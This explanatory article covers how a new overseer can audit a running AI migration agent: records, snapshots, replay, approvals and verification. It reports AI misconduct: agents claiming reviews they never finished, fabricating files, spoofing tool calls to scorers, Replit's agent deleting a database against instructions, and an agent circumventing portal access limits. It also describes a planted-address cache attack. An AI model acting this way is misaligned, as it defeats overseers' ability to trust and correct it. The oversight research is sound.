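The test measured how often each kind of record revealed that something was wrong, and how often it led to the exact step where the trouble began:

| Records available | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Exact root-cause step found |
|---|---|---|---|
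| Standard lifecycle traces (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Every state transfer, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Every state transfer, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard traces revealed the root cause in 13 of the 120 faulty runs, the tool log in 20 and the full records in 118. The standard traces also led to false alarms on 42 sound runs. They had no lasting record of approvals, so approved privileged actions looked like violations. Each of the six fault types occurred in 20 runs, so the tool log may have revealed the cause every time for one type and never for the other five.

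When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between inputs and outputs from the full records, the share of root causes found fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approvals and cache identifiers instead lowered it to 65%, and removing the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite lowered it to 83.3%. The checks that didn't use a model missed only the lost constraints that a summary had reworded without dropping a recognizable identifier.

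These numbers are weaker evidence about ordinary failures than they seem, because Shah and Kathrotia chose types of fault that their records were designed to catch. A log with no count of approvals can't show that an agent used one twice, so the choice of faults partly determined the weaker records' poorer results. The test does establish that the extra fields are sufficient for these six faults and that common formats lack those fields. It doesn't show how often such faults occur, or how the full records would do with a fault that nobody had thought of, such as an engineer's unrecorded repair. Shah and Kathrotia call for broader tests on live systems.

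There is some independent evidence that failures are hard to diagnose from existing logs. On Who&When, a collection of logs from failed multi-agent runs, the best of three early methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Those methods date from 2025, and today's models would probably do better, but they still can't read information that the logs omit. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking monitor and found that the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps.

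### What published systems and the law provide

Protection against tampering is also uncommon in published work. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 review of 71 works, found no system whose description established that it kept tamper-evident traces, or traces that an independent party could vouch for. As described, the systems write to logs that their operator could later edit, shorten or reorder. Such logs are good enough for programmers debugging their own agent, but a regulator or an incident responder from another company needs more.

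The finding is based on published descriptions, so some of the systems may have protections that aren't in their papers. The survey also started from 15 works and followed citations, so it could easily have missed a system. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system called AEGIS that signs and chains its record of every tool call, and *aiAuthZ*, *Mandato* and *Agent Flight Recorder* all appeared in the months after June. Tamper-evident logs for agents clearly exist by now, but the company in the migration run may not have one.

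The EU AI Act will give companies in the European Union some legal duties to keep logs, but these don't apply yet. Article 12 covers logging, and Articles 19 and 26 cover retention. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system's operation and the system after its sale. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, according to the aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide.

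According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use such a system, must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers, the companies that develop the systems.

The application dates changed in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before its date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

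These duties probably wouldn't apply to the migration run. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and moving ordinary business databases isn't one of them. Even where the duties apply, they may not give a new overseer what the job requires. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that logging under Article 12 isn't enough to settle a claim about what an agent did, because the article doesn't specify who should write the log.

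The six-month minimum looks more useful. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Services Australia, the agency concerned, heard about it on 10 September, 12 weeks later. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had any from the day of the incident.

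### What better records cost

Storage is the smallest burden, at least for text. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes each, because they contain identifiers and hashes and only point to the full text. If the migration run makes 5,000 tool calls with three transfers of state around each, its audit records take up about 8 megabytes. At the speeds they measured, writing those records would lengthen six days of work by roughly a quarter of a second. Checks that need a model take more time, since each adds a model call. The main exception on storage is agents that work by looking at a screen, because a thousand archived screenshots can take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

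The full text must also be kept after the run ends. Shah and Kathrotia point out that any part of a transcript that contributed to a lasting memory must be kept as long as that memory exists. If the company deletes its transcripts after six months but keeps the memory file, a later overseer will find the line about deleting old databases but won't be able to trace it to the help page it came from.

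Privacy is harder to deal with. *From Agent Traces to Trust* warns that traces may contain personal data, confidential documents and credentials. A takeover gives another reader access to the traces. Whenever the migration agent checks a copy by looking at a few rows, customer data may end up in the transcript. If the agent types a password into a command, the log records the password, and anyone who can read the log can use it.

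Keeping less data reduces this risk, but it can remove material that an auditor would check. A hash chain makes the conflict worse, because deleting an old record breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and computing each row's hash from the decision and a digest of those contents. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted contents and leaves the row, so the chain still verifies. *Mandato* stores hashes in place of sensitive values, so anyone later given an original value can check it against its hash. Ordinary hashes protect short values such as phone numbers poorly, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest hashes that require a secret key.

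Once the contents are erased, the remaining row proves that the agent asked to do something on Wednesday and that the system allowed it, but the next overseer can no longer read exactly what the agent asked for. It is better for the harness to replace passwords with references before it writes anything. If a password has already reached the log, the company can change it, which is usually easier than finding every copy.

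## Snapshots, replay and unfinished actions

Reading the records takes hours, and the migration run keeps changing in the meantime. One option is to copy everything now and study the copy, but copying also takes time because the harness, the subagents and the two hosts keep their data in different places.

### How a copy can show a state that never existed

Suppose the colleague takes a snapshot of the harness's storage at 3:00. At 3:05 the harness orders a subagent to copy database 34, and the subagent receives the order. At 3:10 the colleague takes a snapshot of the subagent's storage. Each snapshot is accurate, but together they show a state the run was never in, where the subagent has received an order that the harness hasn't sent. If someone restarted the run from these snapshots, the harness would find no record of the order and send it again, and two jobs would be copying database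 34.

Copying in the opposite order causes a different problem. If the subagent is copied at 3:00 and the harness at 3:10, the copies show an order that was sent but not received. This can happen in a running system because messages take time to arrive, but the copies don't include the message in transit. After a restart, the harness would wait for a report on database 34 from a subagent that had never received the order.

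Computer scientists use the word "cut" for a division of a run's events into those that a snapshot includes and those that it leaves out. A cut is consistent if it includes the causes of everything in it:

if b is in the cut and a ≺ b, then a is in the cut

Here a ≺ b means that a happened before b in the same program, that a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or that a chain of such steps leads from a to b. The copies from 3:00 and 3:10 break the rule because they include the receipt of an order but not its sending.

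### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

Saving everything at the same instant would solve the problem, but separate machines don't share an exact clock. In 1985, the computer scientists Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, described a method that needs no shared clock and doesn't stop the system. Each participant saves its own state and uses a special message, the marker, to separate what it sent before saving from what it sent afterwards. There are two rules:

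- After saving its state, a participant sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
- A participant that receives a marker and hasn't saved its state yet does so at once, and records that channel as empty. If it has already saved its state, it records the messages that arrived on that channel after the save and before the marker.

In the migration run, the harness sends orders to the subagent on one channel and receives reports on another. The subagent is about to finish database 33.

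1. The harness saves its state, which contains no order for database 34, and sends a marker to the subagent.
2. The harness sends the order to copy database 34.
3. The subagent, which has received neither message, finishes database 33 and sends a report.
4. The marker arrives. The subagent saves its state (33 finished, no order for 34), records the order channel as empty and sends a marker back.
5. The order arrives, too late for the snapshot, and the subagent starts on database 34.
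6. The report on database 33 reaches the harness. The harness has saved its state but hasn't received the returning marker, so it records the report as a message in transit.
7. The marker arrives and the snapshot is complete.

In the snapshot, nobody has sent or received an order for database 34, and a report on database 33 has been sent but not delivered. A run restarted from the snapshot would deliver the report once and send the order once.

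The real run was never in this state either. By the time the subagent finished database 33, the harness had already sent the order for 34. But neither event influenced the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order with the same result. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could always have reached the recorded state from its state when recording began, and then gone on to its state when recording ended.

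The snapshot is enough to detect conditions that never go away by themselves, such as a deadlock in which the main agent is waiting for a subagent's report while the subagent waits for the main agent's answer. A deadlock that appears in the snapshot still exists when the recording ends. If none appears, there was none when the recording began, but one may have formed since.

The method assumes that channels deliver every message in sequence. If the order for database 34 could overtake the marker, the snapshot could again record the impossible state. Every participant must also follow the method's rules, but a customer's mail server won't respond to a marker.

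A harness can often get a consistent copy more simply by copying between steps. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves an agent's workspace each time a new step begins, when everything the last step changed is already on disk. But with two subagents copying databases in the background, there may be no moment when all work has paused.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, apply Chandy and Lamport's model to agents. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint (a saved snapshot) per run, and looked for mismatches that could change the task's outcome. In 489 of the 1,735 runs, the restored parts were inconsistent with each other. All 489 came from two systems, Hermes and Cline, which can restore an agent's files to one point and its conversation to another. For example, the restored conversation may record that the tests passed, while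 the restored files are from before the repair.

E2B, which runs agents in isolated virtual machines, had no inconsistent checkpoints because it briefly pauses the machine and copies files and memory together. LangGraph and CrewAI also had none, but only because they save only their own records of the workflow and no files that could contradict them. In 628 of their 694 runs, the checkpoint left out something the agent needed to continue safely.

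### How a database recovers from a crash

A snapshot starts going out of date as soon as it is complete. Databases deal with this by taking an occasional checkpoint and logging every later change. Write-ahead logging requires the description of a change to reach durable storage before the changed data overwrites the old data. After a crash, the log therefore describes every change that reached the stored data, and possibly some that didn't.

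Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES*, described in 1992 a recovery method based on this rule, which IBM's Db2 and Microsoft's SQL Server use. It works with transactions, groups of changes that must take effect together or not at all. Suppose a database of customer addresses crashes and leaves this log:

| Record | Transaction | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | Customer 17: old host → new host |
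| 102 | B | Customer 18: old host → new host |
| 103 | A | Commit (the transaction is complete) |

Each page of data carries the number of the last record applied to it. On disk, customer 17's page carries the number 95, so change 101 never reached it. Customer 18's page carries 102. Recovery takes three passes:

1. Analysis: ARIES reads the log from the last checkpoint to the end. It finds that A committed, that B did not, and which pages may be out of date.
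2. Redo: It repeats history by applying every logged change that is missing from the data, even those of unfinished transactions. Since 95 is less than 101, it applies record 101. It skips record 102, which the page already contains.
3. Undo: It reverses the unfinished transactions, starting with the newest change. Customer 18 goes back to the old host. ARIES logs this reversal as record 104, so that another crash during recovery won't make it reverse the same change twice.

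A transaction can span several databases, and one of them may crash after guaranteeing that it can commit its part but before receiving the final decision. During recovery, ARIES restores the transaction's changes, keeps them locked and leaves the transaction "in doubt" until the decision arrives.

### What an agent can replay

The analysis pass also works well for agents. If the harness writes "about to switch customer 17" before the call and "switched customer 17" after it, the colleague can search for every "about to" entry that has no matching "switched" entry. These entries identify the in-flight actions, which are in the same category as ARIES's in-doubt transactions.

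Redo also works for the harness's own records. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that computes everything the model sees from the log, so two logs with the same records produce the same view. The harness also stores what it is about to start, so that the next pass can repair the damage if the process is killed. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves that if a harness commits its updates atomically, a restart never leaves a partial update in place.

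This kind of replay uses the model's recorded outputs and doesn't call the model again. If the model asked to switch customer 17 at step 2,214, the replay inserts the recorded request at that step. The colleague can rebuild the working context of any step this way, provided the log includes the summaries as well as the messages.

Calling the model again is a different operation, because the answer may change. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that this happens even with the model's randomness setting at zero, since rounding on graphics processors can alter the output. When Wu and colleagues let agents continue from restored checkpoints, 67.7% of the new runs differed from the original in a way that mattered to the task. Often the restored state didn't determine the next step, such as whether to inspect a file or change it first. Running copies of an agent from a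 checkpoint may help predict what it will do, but can't establish what it did earlier.

Repeating the tool calls is worse, because rerunning Wednesday's calls would send that day's emails again. Even harmless calls may return different results. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, treats restoring a checkpoint and replaying a run as separate operations. It counts a result as unverified if it depends on a point where the replay diverged, for example at a command that uses the network.

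Undo is the part of database recovery that applies least to agents. ARIES can reverse a change because it has the old value and controls the page. An agent usually has to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the saga, a database pattern from 1987, and describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the original action, so the approver can inspect them.

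A compensating action may not restore the previous state. The colleague could point customer 17 back to the old host in seconds, but the old host would lack anything the customer's staff had saved on the new one since Wednesday.

### Actions with an unknown outcome

On Saturday afternoon, the agent asks the new host's provider for a bigger disk, at extra cost, and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request. The provider may have created the disk, but the network may have lost the reply. Or the provider may still be working on it. The harness can't tell these cases apart, so it should log the timeout as "unknown", and nobody should treat it as "done" or "not done".

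Software sometimes records an unknown outcome as a definite one, and there can be good reasons for this. According to Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, when an interruption leaves a tool call without a result, its agent framework by default records the call as an error. This keeps the call in the transcript and stops the model from silently running it again. But the colleague may then see "error" for a call that did create a disk, which is now costing money.

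Neither acting first nor saving the record first is safe if the agent is interrupted between the two steps. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one at that point. They counted a failure when the recovered agent repeated an action that had happened or skipped one that hadn't. There were 90 failures when the action came first and 93 when the record came first. Because the researchers placed every interruption in this gap, the results don't measure how often such interruptions happen in practice. Writing one record before the action and another after it doesn't close the gap, but it at least lets the next overseer see which actions may or may not have happened.

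One way to resolve an action whose outcome is unknown is to repeat it with an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to the original request and the provider stores. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result instead of, for example, creating a second disk. This works only if the provider supports idempotency keys and the repeated request uses the original key.

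An agent may generate a new key when it retries a request. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent transfer money through a simulated bank that used each request's reference number as the key for detecting duplicates. After a crash, the system restored the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent tried again with a new reference number. The bank paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The model was Qwen3-32B, but a better one wouldn't necessarily avoid the mistake, because it can't reuse a number that the restore has removed from its context. The harness should therefore generate the key and store it where a restore can't remove it.

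The alternative is to check whether the action took effect before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that does this by querying the outside system. The colleague can also check by hand, by logging in to the provider's site and looking for the disk. If it is there and clearly belongs to this request, the colleague knows the request went through. If it isn't there, the provider may still be creating it, and an immediate retry could produce two disks.

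### One approval, several uses

Retries matter more when the action needed somebody's permission. A single-use token, a code that works once, is not enough to prevent an approved action from running twice, as Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. For example, a user approves one transfer of $500. The agent uses its token and the money goes out, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks again. The system that issues tokens records only that the first token was used, so it issues a second one for the same approval, and another $500 goes out.

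Xu and colleagues, whom Shah and Kathrotia cite on repeated approvals, tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. Whether a repeated proposal becomes a repeated payment depends on the controls around the agent.

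To prevent that, Xu and colleagues count uses in one durable record per user confirmation, however many tokens the confirmation leads to. Before calling the outside service, their system marks one use as "prepared" and derives the idempotency key from the record. After a crash, it finds the prepared use and repeats the request with the same key. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process, this produced no duplicate effects as long as the service honoured the key. If the service ignores the key, the record still limits how many uses the system starts, but a retry can repeat the payment.

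The record must also be stored where a restore can't rewind it. In the migration run, approval 6 allows 40 switches and the agent has used 31. If the colleague restored Wednesday's snapshot from just after customer 17, and that snapshot included the count, the count would go back to 17. The agent could then make 23 more switches, for a total of 54 under an approval for 40.

Zheng and colleagues showed the same effect with single-use approvals to delete customer data. After a restore, the agent again held an approval it had already used, with no memory of using it. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only its signature, but every attempt failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. Two attempts are a small sample, but the mechanism makes the outcome depend little on chance. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed in March 2026 guaranteed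 that an outside action would happen exactly once.

A new overseer who starts a second run from a copy of the first faces the same danger. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that agents run on, deals with it by dropping pending actions from the copy and removing permissions that are expired, revoked or limited to a set number of uses. The agent then has to ask for those permissions again, which is a minor inconvenience after a change of overseer.

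### What a rollback leaves on the server

A rollback can restore the files, the transcript and the approval count but leave the cache on the model's server unchanged. This cache stores earlier computations so the server doesn't have to process the same text twice. If an application deletes a rejected plan from the transcript but continues with the same cache, the plan still affects the model's output.

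*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, reports that leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. In the test, an agent read a text that named an attacker's address as the recipient of a sensitive document. The application rejected that branch and deleted it from the transcript, but kept the cache. It then told the agent to deliver the document, which only the finance desk was authorized to receive. In those 25 cases, the agent sent it to the attacker, although the request did not contain the attacker's address.

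To show that the cache was responsible, Zhang and Yang gave the model the same final input with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The document then went to the right place in all 63 cases. LangGraph's rollback feature cleaned the transcript but left the cache out of date, and the decision changed in 25 of 45 cases.

The 63 cases combine seven open-weight models with three routes for the planted text and three strengths of wording. Three of the models produced 24 of the 25 failures, and three others never failed. The overall rate of 40% therefore depends heavily on the choice of models and isn't an estimate of how often rollbacks fail. All seven models are also small by current standards, with at most 36 billion parameters. In every case, the leftover cache had the same effect as leaving the text in the prompt, so a model that resists planted text in its prompt should also resist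 it in the cache. Even text that didn't look like an attack, because it mentioned a recipient without giving an instruction, changed the decision in 7 of 21 cases.

For the problem to occur, the application must also keep a session's cache. Many servers are safe because they reuse stored computations only where they match the text of the new request. Zhang and Yang list the status of commercial providers' hidden caches as unknown.

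If the engineer rejected one of the agent's plans on Thursday, the colleague could therefore read a clean transcript on Saturday while the agent still acts on the rejected plan. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript prevents this. If a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending the full prompt again without the stored session, or changing its beginning so that the old computations no longer match. They also want every rollback to leave a record that links the restored files, transcript and memory to a particular cache and lists the outside effects that remain.

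### Pausing compared with live inspection

Whether the colleague should pause the run is partly a question of what is at stake, but the technical effects are fairly predictable. They depend on what stops:

| | Reading while the run continues | Holding back new steps | Freezing the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | Continue | Stop after the current step | Stop at once |
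| Copies of databases 32 and 33 | Continue | Commands already running can finish | Stop partway |
| Cleanup on the old host | Runs at two o'clock | Runs at two o'clock | Runs at two o'clock |
| Leases and connections | Stay alive | Stay alive if the harness keeps renewing them | May expire or close |
| Copy of the state | May be inconsistent | Consistent once running actions have finished | Consistent inside the machine only |

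The colleague disturbs the run least by only reading, because a question typed to the agent goes into its working context and may change what it does next.

Freezing the machine preserves the most detail, including the contents of memory and half-finished commands. A freeze of a few seconds, like E2B's, is usually harmless, but a freeze of several hours can do damage because everything outside the machine continues. For example, a job due on the frozen machine at midnight may run late or not at all, depending on the scheduler, while jobs on other machines run on time.

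A lease is a temporary claim on a resource that its holder has to keep renewing. Suppose the subagent copying database 33 has a ten-minute lease that keeps other workers away. If the colleague freezes the subagent for an hour, the lease expires and another worker may start on the same database. When the first subagent resumes, it will continue as if it still had the lease, unless it checks.

Open connections fail in a similar way. The copy of database 33 uses a network connection, which the old host may close after a few minutes of inactivity. When the machine resumes, the copy may fail with half a table written. Login sessions can also expire.

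Cloudflare's framework can treat a stalled stream of model output as an interruption and automatically schedule a continuation. If the colleague pauses the agent by blocking its connection to the model without notifying the harness, the framework may attempt to resume the task.

It is usually gentler to let running actions finish and start no new ones. Cloudflare's framework can report when an agent has no pending tool results, no pending approvals and no active turn, and a program can wait for this up to a time limit. In the migration run, the main agent and both subagents would start nothing new while the copy commands finish. The colleague could then copy the agents' state piece by piece without ending up with a combination that could never have existed, though the wait might use up several of the ten hours before the cleanup.

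After any long pause, some of the agent's information will be out of date. In 198 of Wu and colleagues' 1,735 runs, the restored agent depended on something external that had changed since the checkpoint. They also found 1,357 expressions in saved states whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them. "Now" was the most common, with 222 uses. If the agent's notes describe customer 34 as offline "now", the colleague should find out when the agent wrote that before letting it continue.

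## Checking the work the agent says it has done

The most important word in the agent's notes is "done", which stands next to 31 of the 40 databases in the progress file. For customer 17, that word could cover three separate claims:

- Reported: the agent wrote that it had copied the database, checked the copy and switched the application.
- Executed: those commands really ran.
- Achieved: customer 17's application is working from a complete copy on the new host, now.

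### Why one claim doesn't guarantee the next

The agent can report a check that it never ran, or run the copy command and end up with half a table. Even a complete copy can become outdated. If one of customer 17's programs still uses the old address, every order that program has taken since Wednesday is on the old host only. The result can also hold even though the agent executed nothing, for example if the engineer moved database 12 by hand.

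Each claim needs its own evidence. The progress file shows only what the agent reported, while the harness's log of tool calls is usually good evidence of what ran. The colleague has to look at the hosts to learn whether the result still holds.

A supervisor who checks only that a file or sent message exists can miss that the agent made up its contents. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents with broken tools and missing files. Some agents invented the contents of a file they couldn't download, saved them to disk and reported success. Anthropic runs a similar test in which it asks a model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should report the problem, but sometimes it makes up the email and sends it.

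A progress file or handoff note is therefore the agent's own account, and the agent saw only part of what happened. It may have marked database 9 as done in good faith because it was working from a summary that had lost the failed check, or because it took a subagent's word for it. The note doesn't count as a check, but it is still useful because it shows the colleague where to look and may be the only record of why the agent did something.

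### A list on which everything starts as failing

Some harnesses make this testimony easier to check. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* gave the details of the early harness in which one agent lists the tasks and another does them one at a time:

1. In the first session, the listing agent gives every feature its own test steps and marks them all as failing. It also writes a startup script and a progress file, and sets up git, a tool that keeps every saved version (a "commit") of the code.
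2. Each later session starts with the progress file and the commit history. The agent runs the startup script and a basic test of the application, so that it finds whatever the last session broke before it adds anything.
3. The agent picks one failing feature, builds it and tests it through an automated browser, as a user would. Only then should it mark the feature as passing.
4. The session ends with a commit and an update to the progress file.

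For a copy of Anthropic's chat site, the list had more than 200 features, according to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*.

The method addresses particular errors. Agents tried to build everything at once, announced that a half-built project was finished, or marked features as working without testing them. They also left broken code for the next session, so each session starts with a test. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) adds duplicated work to these errors. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, for the file because models were less likely to overwrite it by accident than ordinary formatted text, according to ericfode in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*.

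Every feature starts out marked as failing, and it stays that way if the agent crashes before finishing it or forgets it. Each feature also has test steps that a newcomer can repeat. The migration agent's progress file has marks but no test steps, so the colleague can't tell what the agent did before making each mark.

An obvious weakness of the method is that the same agent builds the feature, tests it and changes the mark. The browser tool also couldn't detect some things a user would see, such as pop-up alerts. In a later harness, Anthropic gave the evaluation to a separate agent. Anthropic warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these stop being true as models improve, so a harness from late 2026 may well look different. Commits can restore an old version of a script but not a customer's orders, so they help less in a migration than in software development.

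### Two agents that were wrong about their own state

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent then told him that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

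The agent was too pessimistic about recovery, an error that is easy to overlook when the usual worry is exaggerated success. An overseer who believed it might have given up on the data or built a new database over it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The difference hardly matters to an overseer, who can check in either case by trying the rollback or reading the manual. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode.

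In the second case, from the same month, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. The moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page. This can happen because moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist may rename the file to the folder's name. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the first.

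Gupta discovered the problem by looking for the folder on his desktop. Slashdot reports that after several unsuccessful searches, the agent told him, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." The confession was more accurate than the agent's earlier belief that the folder existed, but both were only the agent's claims, whereas the folder's absence was conclusive evidence.

### How often agents report work they haven't done

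Both agents are well over a year old, and models have improved greatly since then. The newest measurements suggest that false reports have become rarer on some kinds of work but are still very common on others.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,140 runs in which agents reviewed collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. The runs covered 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Nothing was broken, every collection fitted into the model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers then compared the final report with the tool calls, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

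Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent said it had done a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Altogether, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

An overseer can use these numbers to judge how much to trust a report that mentions no gap. There were 366 complete runs and 622 incomplete runs with a misleading report. So if a report mentioned no gap, the chance that the agent had opened every file was at most 366 in 988, or about 37%.

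The false claims also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (76.8%), but that admission warned their readers.

Subagents didn't solve the problem. When the researchers required six of the models to use them, agents more often opened every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The migration agent has also used subagents, and a main agent can only report gaps it knows about.

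Anthropic's *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives a far lower figure. A classifier looked for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The two results are compatible. Anthropic calculated its rate over all episodes, including those in which the model had done everything it reported, and set its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions. Smyth and colleagues chose long, tedious tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they caution against applying their rates to all agent work. The models they tested are also at least one version behind the best models of December 2026. Still, their study is probably the closer comparison for the migration run, because checking 40 databases is long and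 tedious.

Other work helps to explain when false reports occur. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and compared the agent's last message with the database. In 1,730 of them the agent had failed at the task. It nevertheless claimed success in just under half of the failures involving airlines and shops, for example by announcing a refund that didn't exist. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was 3%. That is only 15 conversations, and telecom tasks differ in other ways, so Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis. It is a plausible one. (AI judges that read the conversations were little better than chance at spotting the false claims.)

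Pressure seems to make agents less honest. *DecepEval* (2026) found more deception in all three of its tasks when the instructions gave the agent an incentive to deceive. In one case, an agent that understood a software defect overstated how much of it had been fixed after the instructions warned that an honest report would bring a penalty. Smyth and colleagues report that METR also found more cheating on its hardest tasks. If the engineer told the migration agent on Thursday that everything had to be finished by Monday, the colleague should put less trust in the marks the agent made after that message.

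Asking the agent directly can help. In tests where a model had come across leaked answers, Anthropic found that Claude models nearly always admitted it when asked afterwards, even if they had left it out of their report. They were less forthcoming when the instructions described using the leak as cheating, so a neutral question such as "Which copies did you not check, or check only partly?" is probably better than an accusation. The answer is still only the agent's own account, but an admission can save hours of searching.

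### Comparing the list with the real systems

In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same thing and explaining every difference. In a takeover, one record lists the effects the work should have had, and the other is what the real systems contain.

The colleague should write the list before looking at the hosts, since it is easy to accept whatever is there as what ought to be there. For each of the 31 databases, it might include:

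- a copy on the new host with every table
- the same contents as the old database had at the moment of the switch
- an application that reads from and writes to the new address
- no new data on the old host since the switch
- a working backup of the new copy

The agent's instructions are a good source for such a list, but probably an incomplete one. For example, people may not have mentioned backups on Monday because the old host made them automatically.

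Next, the colleague should read the systems through a separate, read-only account that the agent doesn't control. They should run a new comparison instead of the agent's checking script, which may print "passed" whatever happens. A dashboard that the agent built has the same weakness, and so does an answer that the agent pastes in after querying the new host.

An agent can also falsify the records of its tool calls. In the July 2026 incident, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried different ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests it happened in the migration run. But a direct query to the new host takes no more effort than reading the transcript, and that kind of tampering can't affect it.

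Customer 17's staff have been adding and deleting records on the new host since Wednesday, so the two databases should no longer match. Comparing total counts could mislead, because a perfect copy now has a different number of records, and a copy that lost 200 old orders might have gained 200 new ones. The colleague has to compare both the number and the contents of the records from before the switch. Any old record missing from the new host needs an explanation. For example, the customer might have deleted it on Friday.

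All this depends on the old databases, so tonight's cleanup could make it impossible to find a bad copy or repair it.

### What ten good databases prove

If a careful comparison takes half an hour per database, checking all 31 would take more than 15 hours, and the colleague has fewer than ten. Checking ten databases would take five hours. If the colleague picks ten at random and all are sound, how many of the other 21 could still be bad?

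If k of the 31 are bad, the probability that a random sample of ten misses all of them is

P(miss) = C(31 − k, 10) / C(31, 10)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For three bad databases, this works out as 21/31 × 20/30 × 19/29, or about 0.296, because each of the three in turn has to be among the 21 that nobody checks.

| Bad databases among the 31 | Chance that ten random checks find none |
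|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% |
| 2 | 45.2% |
| 3 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 19.0% |
| 5 | 12.0% |
| 6 | 7.4% |
| 7 | 4.4% |

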